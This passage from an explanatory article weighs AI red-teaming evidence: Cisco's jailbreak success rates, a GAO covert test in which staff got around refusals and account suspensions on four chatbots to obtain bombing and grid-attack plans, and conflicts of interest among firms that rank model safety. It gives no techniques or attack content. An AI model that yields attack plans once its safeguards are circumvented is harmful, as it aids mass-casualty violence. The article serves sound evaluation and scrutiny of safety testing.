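The 88% is the highest rate in the test, not a typical one. In Cisco's earlier test of 15 models, attack conversations had succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that resistance still varies a lot. The finding that no model was fully resistant is a very weak basis for comparison, because a single success is enough for a model to fail. If a model gave way in only 1% of conversations, a tester who held 300 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

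The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, went further in one respect by checking whether the answers would work. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), published on 16 October, describes tests GAO staff ran in the spring on the four most-used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two platforms produced plans for a mass-casualty attack with an explosive, and two produced plans for an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the staff got around those safeguards with common techniques. Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

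This is strong evidence that the platforms' safeguards were inadequate. Four successes out of four would have been unlikely if the average platform could withstand such an effort more than about half the time (the 95% lower bound on the average success rate is 47%).

The results can't be used to rank the platforms, however. GAO randomly assigned each one to a scenario and to a letter from A to D, and published the results by letter, so readers can't tell which platform got which result.

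Publishing the platforms' names would not have helped much. Each platform faced only one scenario, so one might have resisted longer than another because planning a grid attack is easier or harder than planning a bombing. Random assignment evens out such differences when each group has many cases, but GAO had only two platforms per scenario. Both platforms in each scenario failed, so only the time taken could have separated them, and GAO warns that this varies with the topic and the user's experience. A ranking would have required testing every platform several times on both scenarios, with the same amount of effort from the testers.

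GAO wanted to find out whether common platforms could help an attacker, and its test design was good enough for that. The tests also predate the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the results don't describe the models on the market when the report came out.

### Who runs the rankings

Unlike GAO, several of the other testers have products to sell. Cisco sells guardrails, and F5 runs its leaderboard on its own commercial attack-testing product. Both benefit when customers conclude that a model's built-in protection isn't enough, which gives them a reason to publicize weak models but no obvious reason to rank one developer above another.

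Gray Swan has a greater potential conflict of interest, because it sells private evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. According to Faisal, it says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still finished last in the November competition, which is some evidence that Gray Swan doesn't favor its partners. On 2 December Gray Swan added hijacking results for a version of the same model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it now appears to be scoring its own product. Anyone can download the tracker's data for free, but the test questions are private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

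Artificial Analysis sells benchmarking services to businesses. It developed the risk categories behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, and with support from many other companies, including Cisco, Gray Swan and Reflection AI. Those companies helped decide which harms to count first. Four of the index's five tests are public benchmarks, which developers can practice on.
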